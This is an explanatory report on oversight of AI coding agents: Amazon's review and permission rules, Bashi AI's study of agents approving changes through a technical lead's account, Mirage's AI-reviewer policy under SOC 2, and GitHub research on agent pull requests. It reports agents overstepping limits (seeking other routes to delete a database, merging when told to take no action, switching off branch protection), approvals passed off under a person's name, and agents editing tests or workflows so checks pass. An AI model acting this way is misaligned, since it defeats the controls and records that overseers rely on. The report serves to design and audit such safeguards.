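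Senior engineers still have good reason to review juniors' AI-assisted work. Before AI, an engineer who could write a complicated change usually understood a fair amount about the system it affected. With an agent, a first-year engineer can produce a plausible change to a system they barely know, and an experienced colleague may be the only person involved who can tell how far the damage could spread. The review can also teach the junior engineer. In an emergency, a company can introduce the rule with an email, while rebuilding permissions across hundreds of systems takes months.

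### What narrower permissions would have done

If Kiro's role had not allowed deletion, the December interruption would almost certainly not have happened. The restriction would have caused little inconvenience, since an engineer who needed to rebuild the environment could have asked a colleague for approval.

The restriction has to cover every route to the same result. Brandwine says that when an agent is told it lacks permission to delete a database, it looks for another way to delete it. In his experience, explaining that the deletion would disrupt production works much better, but Amazon also prohibits some destructive actions outright, sets a maximum level of access for each agent, and generates narrower permissions for each task.

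Amazon also gives every agent its own identity, so the logs show when an agent acted on behalf of a named person. This fixes part of what went wrong in December, when the system couldn't distinguish Kiro from its operator. Amazon can then require a second person's approval whenever an agent tries to delete something in production. It would also have to stop the operator from giving that approval, as GitHub does with a developer who asks Copilot for a change.

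Permissions are a less complete answer to the March failures, because the engineer who followed the bad advice was presumably authorized to change that system, and somebody has to be able to change a shop's configuration. But a company can limit how much one change affects at once. After the 2017 outage, AWS said it would prevent a similar incorrect input from causing the same kind of failure, and would divide part of the affected storage system into smaller "cells" so that it could recover faster, according to ITPro's *AWS blames human error and S3's gargantuan scale for outage* (2017). Dividing a system this way can also help contain a mistake that every reviewer has missed.

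### The cost in senior time

There are no public figures for how many hours the sign-off rule would have taken, so this is a rough calculation from assumed numbers. If a senior engineer signs off two AI-assisted changes a day for each of five colleagues, and reading each change carefully takes 20 minutes, the reviews take three hours and 20 minutes a day. If agents double the number of changes, the reviews take six hours and 40 minutes, which leaves almost no time for the senior engineer's own work. Changes would also wait whenever that engineer was in meetings or on holiday.

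Senior engineers already spend time correcting AI's mistakes. In a July 2025 survey by the cloud company Fastly, nearly 30% of them said that fixing AI output used up most of the time it had saved, compared with 17% of junior developers. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes an unnamed Amazon engineer who said that people relied on AI so much that they had essentially stopped reviewing code. If that is common, many required signatures would come from people who hadn't read the change.

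Amazon also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day, though Amazon disputes that the cuts caused the outages. Even if they didn't, engineers who spend more time on incidents have less time to review their colleagues' code.

The rule could take up much less of senior engineers' time if it applied to fewer changes. Wharton's article recommends senior review only for AI-assisted changes that affect things like revenue, compliance or customer experience. Most of the value of that version comes from selecting changes by what they affect, because a faulty change to the checkout can lose just as many orders if a person wrote it without AI.

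### Sorting changes by AI involvement

Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to employees who spoke to the Financial Times. The target covers developers rather than changes, but if a company meets it, a large share of its changes will involve AI. If most changes are labelled AI-assisted, the label is of little use for deciding which ones need extra review.

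This is true even if AI-assisted changes are riskier. The code-review company CodeRabbit found about 1.7 times as many issues in AI-written pull requests as in human-written ones. If the same ratio holds for serious faults, which is a generous assumption, then when AI is involved in 10% of changes, those changes contain about 16% of the serious faults, and reviewing them first is a reasonable use of time. When AI is involved in 80% of changes, reviewers would have to read all of those to cover about 87% of the serious faults, which is barely better than choosing the same number of changes at random.

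Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no data on this. If mistakes are no more common, knowing that a change is AI-assisted doesn't help decide whether it needs more review, however many changes are AI-assisted. Holger Mueller, an analyst quoted in Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding*, argues that AI code should be judged against the human error rate. By that standard, a rule that singles out AI-assisted changes needs evidence that they fail more often than similar changes by the same engineers working without AI.

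The definition of "AI-assisted" is also a problem, because a rule for "any" such change applies whether an engineer accepted one automatically completed line, asked a chatbot how a function works, or had an agent write the whole change. Engineers who want to avoid a day's wait have a reason not to mention the first two. Amazon's engineers would have had conflicting incentives, because the company was closely tracking whether they used AI.

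Senior engineers are trusted because they are better at spotting mistakes in AI-generated code, but a rule that exempts them would also leave much of that code without the extra review. In Fastly's survey, they shipped nearly two and a half times as much of it as junior engineers.

Whether AI wrote a change is more useful as one factor among several. Meta's RADAR uses the source of a change to choose a risk threshold, and it judges each runbook by that runbook's recent record. A company could similarly review a new agent's changes closely at first and relax the review as the agent builds up a record on a particular system. Amazon's list of 335 systems is a better starting point for deciding where two people should always review changes than which tools the engineer used. The list would probably have covered both publicly described March incidents, including the one in which AI apparently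 played no part.

### After the ninety days

If the reset began around the meeting on 10 March, it would have ended in early June. Treadwell had described it as temporary and promised more durable safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others on AI agents. Amazon doesn't appear to have announced whether the two-reviewer requirement continued after the reset.

Amazon's later statements suggest little enthusiasm for requiring a signature on every AI-assisted change. On 20 June, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance* (Lyons, 2026) quoted Brandwine as saying "we're not huge fans of human-in-the-loop". His reason was approval fatigue, which he said sets in quickly. He would keep human approval for cases that absolutely need it, and hold the person who deploys an agent responsible for any outage it causes. Brandwine works in security and was talking about agents' actions, so his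 view isn't necessarily the shop's policy on code review.

In October, Amazon published a memo to its software engineers about their role, which Terkowitz (2026) introduces in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*. The memo tells engineers who don't yet use AI in their daily work to start as soon as possible, and predicts that AI will be at the centre of software engineering. It also recommends judging engineers by long-term outcomes, and warns that costs and complexity can rise when managers set targets for AI use or lines of code. If engineers adopt AI as the memo asks, a rule for AI-assisted changes would soon cover nearly everything that junior and mid-level engineers write.

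## Bashi AI and Mirage Security: showing an auditor who approved a change

Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, has an approval on record for all 263 changes that people and agents merged into its main branch between 3 and 16 October 2026. For 71 of them, nobody can establish whether a person or an agent gave the approval. Mirage Security avoids that doubt by openly letting an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes, under a policy the company worked out with its auditors.

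### What SOC 2 requires

Both companies are subject to SOC 2 audits, in which an independent accountant assesses how a service company protects its customers' data. Bashi is preparing for one because prospective clients asked how it would protect their confidential financial documents.

CC8.1, the SOC 2 criterion on production changes, calls for companies to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. Manji (2026) points out in *Who Approved This?* that it doesn't prescribe a second human reader. Manji is Bashi's technical lead and wrote the study that uncovered the 71 approvals.

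A company chooses its own controls to meet CC8.1, and the auditor tests whether it followed them. Bashi chose to require a passing test and an approval from someone other than the change's author. If a company tells its auditor that a second engineer reviews every change, it has to show that one did, even though another arrangement could have satisfied CC8.1.

### Stricter expectations for financial systems

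Systems that feed an organisation's accounts face stricter expectations, because someone who can both write and release a change could use it to hide fraud. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, describes the aim of separating duties in its *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* as ensuring that "one individual does not control all critical stages of a process". The duties that an agency may need to give to different people include programming, testing, authorising changes and moving code into production.

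Under GAO's manual, planned changes need authorisation, testing and approval before release. In an emergency, these steps can follow shortly after release. GAO also recognises that some duties can't be separated, as would often be the case in a team of three engineers, and expects management to reduce the resulting risk in other ways.

Under *AS 2110*, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), auditors of US public companies should understand the risks that IT creates for a company's financial reporting. These include unauthorised changes to programs, and IT staff who have more access than their duties require, "thereby breaking down segregation of duties" (or separation of duties). The standard describes the risks and leaves the company to design the controls.

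Companies already struggled with this before agents wrote much of their code. KPMG's *IT controls and ICFR* (2024), on internal control over financial reporting, reports that serious weaknesses in how companies manage changes often arise because the same people can develop software and alter the live system. KPMG adds that giving developers more freedom over releases had increased the number of such problems. An agent that uses a developer's login has both powers and can use them many more times a day.

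COSO, a group of accounting and auditing bodies, publishes the framework that many US companies use to assess their financial controls. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) recommends human checking in proportion to the risk, and separating the power to configure an AI system from the power to approve what it produces. For changes to AI systems themselves, such as a new prompt or model, COSO accepts independent validation by either a person or software. But it leaves the established rules for other changes in place, so a company can't cite it as permission to stop having a second person approve changes to its accounting software. Consistent with that, Meta excludes code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act from automatic approval.

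COSO's definition of reliance is its most useful idea for code review. A company relies on an AI system when it uses the system's output as part of the evidence that a financial control works. In COSO's example, AI matches accounting entries to their supporting documents, and a manager approves the entries after looking only at the AI's matches. The company then has to record the prompt, configuration and model version, and explain how it chose samples and resolved exceptions. If the manager repeats the matching on at least a sample of the entries, the company may need less evidence about the AI.

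The same reasoning could apply to an engineer who approves a change to a billing system after reading only an agent's review of it. The approval is in the engineer's name, but the control depends on the agent, so an auditor would have good reason to ask which model did the review and what instructions it had.

### Agents using people's accounts

Bashi's software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts memos for analysts at credit funds. Between 21 July and 16 October 2026, the team merged 786 pull requests. Manji associates 657 of them with agents, some because they carried an explicit marker and the rest because they came from Manji's account, where agents opened nearly all the pull requests.

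Manji directed many Claude Code sessions in parallel, mostly through that one GitHub account. One session reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, while another ran the merges. No agent had its own account, although an agent's identity is often visible in public GitHub projects.

An engineer's agent could therefore write a change under the engineer's name, and Manji's agent could approve it under Manji's name. GitHub would record that one colleague had approved another's work, which was all that Bashi's rule required.

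Bashi began enforcing the rule without exceptions on 3 October. Over the next two weeks, excluding a dependency bot's routine updates, 263 pull requests merged into the main branch, and every one had a valid approval and a passing test. In 192 cases the approval came from one of the two engineers' accounts. In the other 71, or 27%, the only valid approval came from Manji's account, and an agent session had submitted it. In 57 of those, the change also carried an agent's marker, so an agent had helped to build it and another agent had submitted its approval.

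Manji compared the questions an auditor is likely to ask with the records GitHub keeps, and the table below summarises the gaps.

| Auditor's question | What GitHub records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The account and the time | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Did they approve the version that merged? | The version each approval applies to | How closely they read a change combined from several smaller ones |
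| Did the required tests pass first? | The version, times and result of each run | What the tests covered on that date |
| Did anything bypass the process? | The current protection settings | Earlier settings, and merges into unprotected branches |
| Who merged it? | The account and the time | Whether a person, a script or an agent did it, and on whose instruction |

### Why 71 approvals are not 71 missing decisions

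An agent that submits an approval may only be passing on a person's decision. Manji made some decisions personally and had a session relay them. In other cases, Manji left the decision to a session with instructions to look for faults. Both produced the same entry on GitHub, and Manji kept no record of which was which, so the number of changes that merged without a human decision could be well below 71 and can't be determined now.

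A human decision wouldn't prove that a person had read the code either. Manji could have accepted an agent's recommendation after reading a two-line summary, and the approval would still have been Manji's decision.

The 192 approvals from the engineers' accounts aren't verified human reviews either. Manji only had transcripts of sessions on one machine, so the study can't show whether agents submitted any of these approvals. One of the two engineers reported using agents to draft reviews. The figure of 71 includes only cases found in the available transcripts, and there may be more.

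Claude Code also deletes those transcripts after about 30 days, so if Manji had started the study in December, the 71 approvals would have looked like any others. GAO expects agencies to keep audit records long enough to support later investigations, and 30 days is short for that purpose. A team that uses agents this way should copy the transcripts somewhere safe before Claude Code deletes them.

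Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to concentrate on changes that reached production, as 43 of the 71 changes had by the end of the study. The auditor would probably assume that the technical lead had approved them. Manji proposes that Bashi use the system description it gives its auditor to disclose the agents' role, and that it back each approval with a record showing that a person with authority owned the decision. No auditor has assessed this proposal. Bashi has no such record for the 71 changes, so disclosure is the only part of the proposal it can still carry out for them.

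The study covers one small company. Its author ran the agents whose actions it describes and wrote the study with Claude's help. But its main finding is embarrassing for Manji and Bashi, which makes it easier to believe. Any team whose agents act through people's accounts could have the same problem without knowing it.

### Checking the exact version that merged

A pull request can change after someone approves it. Suppose a colleague approves the online shop's rounding fix at 10:00, and an agent adds another edit at 10:05. The tests pass on the new version at 10:15, and the fix merges at 10:20. Counting approvals and test runs would show one approval and one passing run, but nobody approved the code that merged.

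Manji wrote a check that catches this. For each merged pull request, it determines whether an account other than the author's approved the final version before the merge. It ignores approvals that the platform dismissed or that the same reviewer replaced with a later review. It then finds the latest run of the required test on that version that began before the merge, and verifies whether that run finished successfully before the merge. The pull request passes only if it meets both conditions.

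Edits after approval were common enough at Bashi to justify this care. From 28 September, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals, affecting a quarter of the pull requests, because the code had changed after a reviewer approved it. In 26 cases, someone had added new commits to the approved version. The others came from bringing a branch up to date or rewriting its history, which may not alter the substance of the change, but a reviewer has to check.

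All 263 merges into the main branch from 3 October passed the check, as expected, because GitHub was enforcing both conditions on that branch. The check is more useful for finding merges that the enforcement missed, since it works from stored records and doesn't assume that the gate was on. It needed about a thousand read-only requests for 786 pull requests, so a company could run it every night.

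It did find such merges. Before 28 September the team wasn't yet working under the rule, and only 103 of 391 merges passed. In the five days before full enforcement, 41 of 59 passed. Most of the failures in those five days happened while enforcement was off under a recorded emergency change, and in a few cases a script had also treated failed tests as passing. Some later merges went into working branches that the rule didn't cover. An agent once merged seven pull requests into such branches in under a minute, before the tests on six of them had begun. An engineer approved the combined change before it reached the main branch.

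In those five days, 17 merges into protected branches lacked the required evidence. Thirteen received an approval afterwards, and four never did. An auditor could accept a late approval under a documented emergency procedure, like the one GAO describes, but the four merges without any approval are harder to defend.

The check can establish that an account approved a particular version at a particular time, but not that a person was using the account. All 71 of the agent-submitted approvals passed it.

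### What the two engineers read

Manji asked the two engineers, E1 and E2, how they reviewed agent-built changes. E1 gave 3 out of 5 to the statement that they read and understood every changed line, explaining, "I usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line". E2 gave it 4.

Even these modest claims look demanding given the workload. On days when an engineer approved anything, the median was 6.5 approvals. Manji describes one pull request, with 922 changed lines, as close to the median size for a group of agent-marked changes. If that was typical, a reviewer would have had about 6,000 lines to read on a median day. At an assumed 500 lines an hour, that would take 12 hours, and both engineers also had their own changes to write. Some of those lines were probably tests or mechanical edits that a reviewer could skim, and many changes outside the group may have been smaller.

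E1 coped by delegating to review agents, which read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. E1 then checked their findings and the text that would appear under E1's name, and decided whether to block the change. In COSO's terms, E1 was relying on the agents but repeating part of their work. That is considerably better than accepting the draft unread, but checking the agents' findings doesn't reveal problems they missed.

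Neither engineer could always tell who had prepared a pull request that came from another person's account. Asked how well they knew this, E1 answered 2 out of 5 and E2 answered 3. E1 said knowing made no difference to the review. It could matter to a company that wants to review a new agent's work more closely until the agent has a track record, because reviewers can't apply that rule without knowing which changes came from the agent.

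Both engineers said review was most useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. E1 found a test that had passed the automated checks, "green by luck", but failed in three of five local runs. The fix went in before the merge. E2 gave the example of boundary values, which are inputs at the edge of what the code should accept, and said that reading the diff alone, "like a model would", added little.

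Agents could also do some of this work. Running a new test five times takes little effort, and a script could do it for every pull request. Choosing the real financial document most likely to expose a wrong figure is harder, because it depends on knowing what borrowers' accounts look like. A small team might ask its reviewers for one test using such a document per risky change, instead of expecting them to read every line.

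E1's reviews also exposed a fault in how the gate counted approvals. E1 approved two agent-built pull requests on the condition that a wrong figure, which would otherwise have passed as valid, be fixed. GitHub recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through Manji's account without the fix. E1 later submitted the fix for one of them separately. Such an error is serious because the product helps people decide whether to lend money. A simple remedy is for reviewers who have a condition to request changes, which GitHub doesn't count as an approval.

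Both people were answering their manager's questions, so they may have softened their criticism of the process and overstated how much they read. The records support their accounts only weakly. Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests from 28 September onward, compared with 2.7% before, which shows that they sometimes objected but not how much they read before approving the rest.

### Separating agents from people

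Manji's main remedy is to give each agent its own identity and give only people the credentials to approve changes. GitHub would then show which approvals came from agents. Amazon gives its agents separate identities for the same reason.

Giving an agent a separate identity isn't enough on GitHub, because the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. The rule that counts approvals has to exclude agents. Manji suggests requiring a code owner's approval and naming only people in the code-owners file, which lists who is responsible for which parts of the code. Agents could still comment and recommend, but their approvals wouldn't meet the requirement.

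A team could apply a similar rule to only its most sensitive code. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a rule that requires a named team to approve changes to chosen files, such as two approvals from the security team for any change to authentication. If the security team contains only people's accounts, an agent with its own identity can't supply either approval. All of these rules depend on keeping people's credentials out of agent sessions, because they fail if an agent can log in as one of those people.

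Agents also need to lose access to the protection settings. Manji's account could approve changes, merge them and suspend the rule that required approval, so every session using it could do the same. The transcripts show several changes to these settings, all made by agent sessions. An auditor would regard one account with all three powers as a weakness even if no agent had ever used it. Agents made the weakness easier to exploit because they could switch a rule off and back on within seconds as part of a routine.

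Written instructions were a poor substitute for narrower permissions. In August, Manji told an agent to do research and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. By 8 October the team had written 45 standing corrections for its agents, but only three had full technical enforcement and seven had partial enforcement. The other 35 existed only as text, so they worked only if a later session received the file and followed it.

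Manji considers having agents record who made each decision, but an agent can write that a person decided even when no person did, so the record isn't independent evidence. An approval the person gives from an account no agent can use is much stronger evidence.

Bashi should be able to spare the time for that approval. Agents submitted 71 approvals over ten working days, or about seven a day. If Manji had spent ten minutes on each, the reviews would have taken about 70 minutes a day. If Manji had instead clicked through a day's seven approvals in one minute, GitHub would still have shown who made the decision, but the reviews would have been no better than before. Manji therefore recommends that a team state what an approval means. For E1, it meant having checked the agents' findings and accepted the change. An auditor told this in advance would know not to assume that E1 had read every line.

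Three days after the study ended, Bashi's agents were still acting through Manji's account. Before the auditor tests its controls, the company plans to give the agents their own identity, count only people's approvals and let only people change the protection settings. These are sensible responses to what went wrong, but Bashi hasn't tried them yet.

### Mirage's openly automated approvals

Mirage Security changed its rule that an engineer had to sign off on every pull request. Mirage's *10x Faster Change Management. Compliance Included* reports that code changes rose by 146% in a year, adjusted for the number of staff. Changes waited until an engineer was free to review them. Mirage and its auditors at Richey May worked out a policy that treats risky and routine changes differently.

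Software classifies each pull request by the files it touches. The high-risk list includes infrastructure, database migrations, encryption, the identity service, third-party packages and the code that keeps customers' data separate. A pull request that touches any of these needs approval from a person other than its author. Every other pull request is low-risk and needs one approval, from a person or the AI reviewer. The files that define the classification are also on the high-risk list, so neither an engineer nor an agent can shorten the list without another person's approval.

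Mirage's AI reviewer, which runs Claude Opus, reads the diff, comments on problems and recommends approval or changes. A separate step then submits a formal review from the reviewer bot's account. If the recommendation is anything less than a clear approval, including "Conditionally Approve", the system requests changes. This rule would have prevented what happened at Bashi, where E1's conditional approvals went through as full approvals.

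At Mirage, low-risk changes that the AI reviewer approves get the label "ai-approved". A person reviews all of them every week, and the company uses any gaps it finds to improve the automation. An auditor can therefore count the AI's approvals, see which rule allowed each one, and check whether a person looked at it later. An auditor could do none of this from GitHub's records of the 71 merges at Bashi, even though a person may have been more involved in some of them than anyone at Mirage is before a low-risk merge.

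Reviewing every AI-approved merge is a much stronger control than checking only a sample, which is Anthropic's practice, but it may save people little reading time. If the weekly reviewer reads each diff as carefully as a colleague would have before the merge, Mirage no longer has to wait for review before merging, but people still do most of the work. A reviewer who only skims the list of merges for anything odd saves time but is less likely to find a subtle fault. Either way, a faulty change can affect customers for up to a week before a person sees it. That is tolerable for a mislabelled button, but less so for a report that gives customers the wrong numbers.

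The classification depends on which files a change touches, so it treats harmless and dangerous edits to the same file alike. This makes the rule predictable and easy to show an auditor, but a serious error in a file that isn't on the list could reach customers with only an AI reviewer's approval. The wrong figure that E1 noticed at Bashi might well have been in such a file. The list's accuracy depends on how well the company knows where damage can start. The weekly reviews should help to correct it, provided that somebody adds a path each time they find a risky change labelled low-risk.

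Mirage's high-risk route has the same vulnerability as Bashi's. Branch protection can require approval from an account other than the author's, but it can't detect whether an agent is using that account. If Mirage's engineers let agents act under their logins, an agent could meet the human-review requirement for the most dangerous changes. The bot's separate account makes the AI's official approvals visible, but it doesn't stop a different agent from approving a change under an engineer's login.

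### Whether auditors will accept it

Mirage involved its auditors in its policy from the start, which is good evidence that CC8.1 can accommodate approvals by AI. Other auditors don't have to agree, and a company with different risks might get a different answer. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the forum of Vanta, a compliance software vendor, a practitioner asked whether anyone had successfully completed a SOC 2 audit with AI-only approvals, and how to stop Vanta's automated tests from flagging each such merge as a failure. Even a company with a cooperative auditor may have to reconfigure tools that are set up for a person to approve every change.

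Other companies report managing it. Vercel says it maintained its SOC 2 compliance while its agent approved low-risk pull requests with no human reviewer. North (2026) explains in *Review is the bottleneck now* that the AI reviewer can also be the only reviewer for low-risk changes at Rewind, which backs up other companies' data. Rewind brought in its head of compliance before any of the AI reviewer's approvals counted. It wrote a document that matches each audit requirement to the mechanism meant to satisfy it, and a risk assessment covering thirteen ways the system could fail, including a malicious change and a model upgrade that worsens the reviewer's judgement without anyone noticing.

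When an agent submits code, Rewind lets the AI reviewer approve it but also requires a person to click the merge button and be accountable for the release. North presents this as separation of duties, since no AI system both writes and releases a change alone. The rule usefully keeps a named person responsible, but that person might be the engineer who asked the agent for the change. A strict reader of GAO's manual might not regard the duties as separate if only one person was involved.

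The click is also weak evidence if agents can make it. At Bashi, agent sessions or their scripts carried out nearly all of the merges that GitHub attributed to Manji. An auditor at a company with Rewind's rule would learn more from finding out whether agents can use the engineers' accounts than from a list of who clicked.

Rewind's early figures were encouraging. About 40% of pull requests qualified for approval by the AI alone, and the company had traced no reverts or incidents to them. But the figures cover only two weeks, and the reviewer's verdicts had no effect in one of them. Many of the changes were one-line version updates to internal libraries that had already passed their own tests. The company will learn much more from its planned quarterly reviews, which will compare revert rates for changes approved by AI and by people.

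### Copilot's approvals

GitHub has let Copilot's approvals count since September 2026, so a company no longer has to build its own reviewer bot to adopt such a policy. In every review, Copilot now assesses whether the change is ready to approve, even where approvals are off. An enterprise can keep approvals off everywhere or let its organisations decide, and they can leave the choice to individual repositories.

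When someone adds new commits after Copilot approves a change, GitHub dismisses the approval, as it would a person's. This helps with the problem Manji's check looks for, where the merged version differs from the approved one. Copilot's approvals also appear under its own name, so an auditor can tell them apart from staff approvals.

The setting is still risky for a company that has promised its auditor that a second person will approve every change. The first merge after turning it on could break that promise, even though the gate would continue to pass every pull request. Before turning it on, the company should agree on a new description of its controls with its auditor. It should also use the path settings to keep Copilot from approving changes to sensitive code, especially anything that feeds into the accounts.

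## Public GitHub projects: what happens to agents' changes in the open

Manji's study covers 786 pull requests from one company. Public GitHub projects keep the same kinds of records, which researchers have used to study tens of thousands of agents' pull requests. Most of these studies draw on AIDev, a collection of more than 932,000 pull requests compiled by Li, Zhang and Hassan. The studies usually use a subset of about 33,600, from projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). Five agents wrote the pull requests in this subset: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin. Codex wrote 65% of them and Claude Code just over 1%, so averages across all five agents mostly reflect Codex.

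AIDev labels a change as agent-written based on clues such as the account that opened it, its branch name or a co-author line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports a check of 325 merged examples. An agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, and a person had actually written 6.2%.

The records show which account committed, commented, approved or merged, and when, but not what anyone read. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, point out that a thirty-second approval looks the same in the data as a thorough review. A maintainer who reads every line and merges without comment may leave no sign of a review.

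### How often people review agents' changes

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review on 61.4% of the agents' pull requests. AI reviewers alone commented on another 22.7%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 15.9%. The study looked for comments, so it counted a silent approval as no review.

Agents' pull requests get much more review in projects where the sample also contains pull requests by people. There, a person took part in reviewing nearly the same share of agents' pull requests (30.1%) as of people's (30.8%). In the remaining projects, by subtraction, about 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Many of those projects may have only one active developer, with no colleague to ask for a review. The 61.4% figure is therefore poor evidence that maintainers treat agents' code more casually than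 people's.

But about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on pull requests from people. A developer can give such an instruction after studying the code or after just seeing that a test failed. Reviewers also go through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code, according to work by Zhong and colleagues cited in Rahman and colleagues' survey of practitioners.

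*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) reports that the same developer both reviewed and modified the agent's contribution in 78.9% of cases. This gives some protection against an agent's mistakes, but it isn't the independent second review that separation of duties requires.

More recent data suggest that people now look at more of these changes but discuss them less. One sign is the fall in unreviewed merges that Agarwal and colleagues found by early 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in open-source AI research projects up to June 2026, people typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of other pull requests. The median gap was 8.1 percentage points, but it disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for most of it.

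In the same projects, reviewers' comments per line fell to 36% of their early 2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on others. The median regular contributor also submitted 183% more code. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that reviewers write about as many comments per contributor as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code.

### Who starts a change and who merges it

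Chung and Hassan recorded which account made the first commit and which one did the merging in 29,585 merged or closed pull requests from AIDev. An agent's account made the first commit at least 96% of the time with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, while a person's account did so at least 95.6% of the time with Codex and Claude Code. People's accounts did nearly all the merging in both groups. Automated accounts merged 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of those merged.

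In 33 of the 54 merges, a person had reviewed the change and a bot only merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review, but they may have merged under a rule a person set up, such as one that merges a change automatically once its tests pass. Chung and Hassan therefore treat 21 as an upper limit on the merges that agents decided for themselves.

The true number could be higher, though, because Chung and Hassan identify agents by account type and name. An agent that uses its developer's login therefore counts as a person, as Bashi's agents would have. For the same reason, a "human-initiated" Codex change may be one that Codex wrote in full from a one-sentence request.

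The path to a merge also varied by agent. About 90% of Copilot's pull requests entered a review stage, while 76.5% of Codex's went straight from initial development to a merge. Projects' own rules about who must approve what probably explain much of this difference. In the 34 projects that used both Codex or Claude Code and the other three agents enough to compare, humans approved a larger share of merges from the first group (59.6%) than from the second (49.7%).

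### Changes to both code and deployment settings

Some pull requests change both a program and the files that control how it is tested, packaged or released. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, found that these make up only about 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests. They matter more than that share suggests, because a mistake in a release file can affect every later change.

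Soualhi and Suleiman used AIDev and a second collection, MOSAIC-3M, which also contains people's pull requests. They kept 26,999 pull requests that were opened in June or July 2025 and merged by the end of August. Mixed changes tend to be larger, and larger changes may take longer whatever they contain, so they paired mixed changes with changes by the same agent that touched only application code. The two changes in a pair had to involve a similar number of application files, the same family of programming languages and the same kind of component, and either both or neither had to include tests. They found a match for about 70% of AIDev's mixed changes.

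The table shows how many changes merged without inspection, meaning that nobody except the author left a comment or a review.

| Group | Matched pairs | Uninspected, application code only | Uninspected, mixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 687 | 47.2% | 43.1% |
| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 80 | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 79 | 21.5% | 19.0% |

Maintainers inspected agents' mixed changes slightly more often than agents' ordinary ones in AIDev, and less often in MOSAIC-3M, though the second result rests on 80 pairs and could be chance. These results don't consistently show that people inspect an agent's work more when it touches deployment files. The gap between agents and people is much clearer, since only about one in five of people's mixed changes merged uninspected, a smaller share than for agents.

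Part of this gap could come from insiders using agents on their own projects, where they need nobody's permission. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore looked separately at 2,232 pull requests from contributors without write access to the project. Other people reviewed 82.7% of the human-written pull requests and 63.6% of the agents'. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, they estimated that the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents' pull requests. That figure looks larger than the gap of 19 percentage points because odds are the ratio of reviewed to unreviewed changes. Even when nobody reviewed a change, someone with write access, or a rule that person had set up, must have accepted it.

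The median time to merge was about half an hour for agents' mixed changes that went uninspected. For those that people inspected, it was 15.6 hours in MOSAIC-3M and 49.8 hours in AIDev. These times include waiting for a reviewer and making corrections, as well as reading the changes. Difficult changes are also more likely to attract comments, and a pull request that stays open longer has more time to receive them.

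The matched pairs give a better idea of the delay that deployment files add. In AIDev, the median difference within a pair was only 50 minutes, although mixed changes took a median of 16.6 hours and ordinary ones 3.5. Most teams would hardly notice the typical delay, but a minority of mixed changes are held up for a long time. In MOSAIC-3M, mixed changes were no slower.

### When a change rewrites its own checks

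Most of these mixed changes, 77% in AIDev and 72% in MOSAIC-3M, touched the files that configure a project's automated testing and releases. When a change edits those files, passing the tests is much weaker evidence that it works.

In the example of the shop whose invoices are off by a cent, an agent that can't make the invoice tests pass could edit the workflow to skip them, or change a test's expected total to match the wrong one. Either way, GitHub would show a green tick, because the code passes the checks as edited. The agent might do this without meaning to cheat, because it has concluded, sometimes correctly, that the test was out of date.

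Soualhi and Suleiman call this a circular verification failure. Their figures cover deployment files and exclude edits to tests, which they classified separately, but the reasoning applies to both. They don't report how many of the uninspected changes weakened a check. Many may have been harmless, such as adding a newer version of a programming language to the list the tests cover.

An attacker can use the same opening deliberately, by contributing a workflow edit that makes the build machine run the attacker's commands, possibly with access to passwords or release keys. Security specialists call this poisoned pipeline execution.

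New features need new tests, so a project can't simply forbid agents to edit tests. It can run the old tests as well as the new ones against the new code, and have a person review any change to the checks. Soualhi and Suleiman recommend requiring human approval and turning off automatic merging whenever a change touches workflow or infrastructure folders. The Claude Code team has a similar rule for its test configuration. These reviews shouldn't take much time, since about half of the mixed changes in AIDev altered only one infrastructure file.

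### After the merge

Merging so much without comment might have consequences later. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. The table shows the revert rates and the share of all pull requests that were merged.

| Author | Share of pull requests merged | Merged changes followed | Reverted within 90 days | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
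| Codex | 82.6% | 17,756 | 6.1% | 63 |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 267 | 10.5% | 495 |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 946 | 11.4% | 96 |
| People | 76.4% | 3,035 | 11.5% | 52 |
| Copilot | 43.0% | 2,094 | 12.5% | 76 |
| Devin | 53.8% | 2,185 | 14.5% | 61 |

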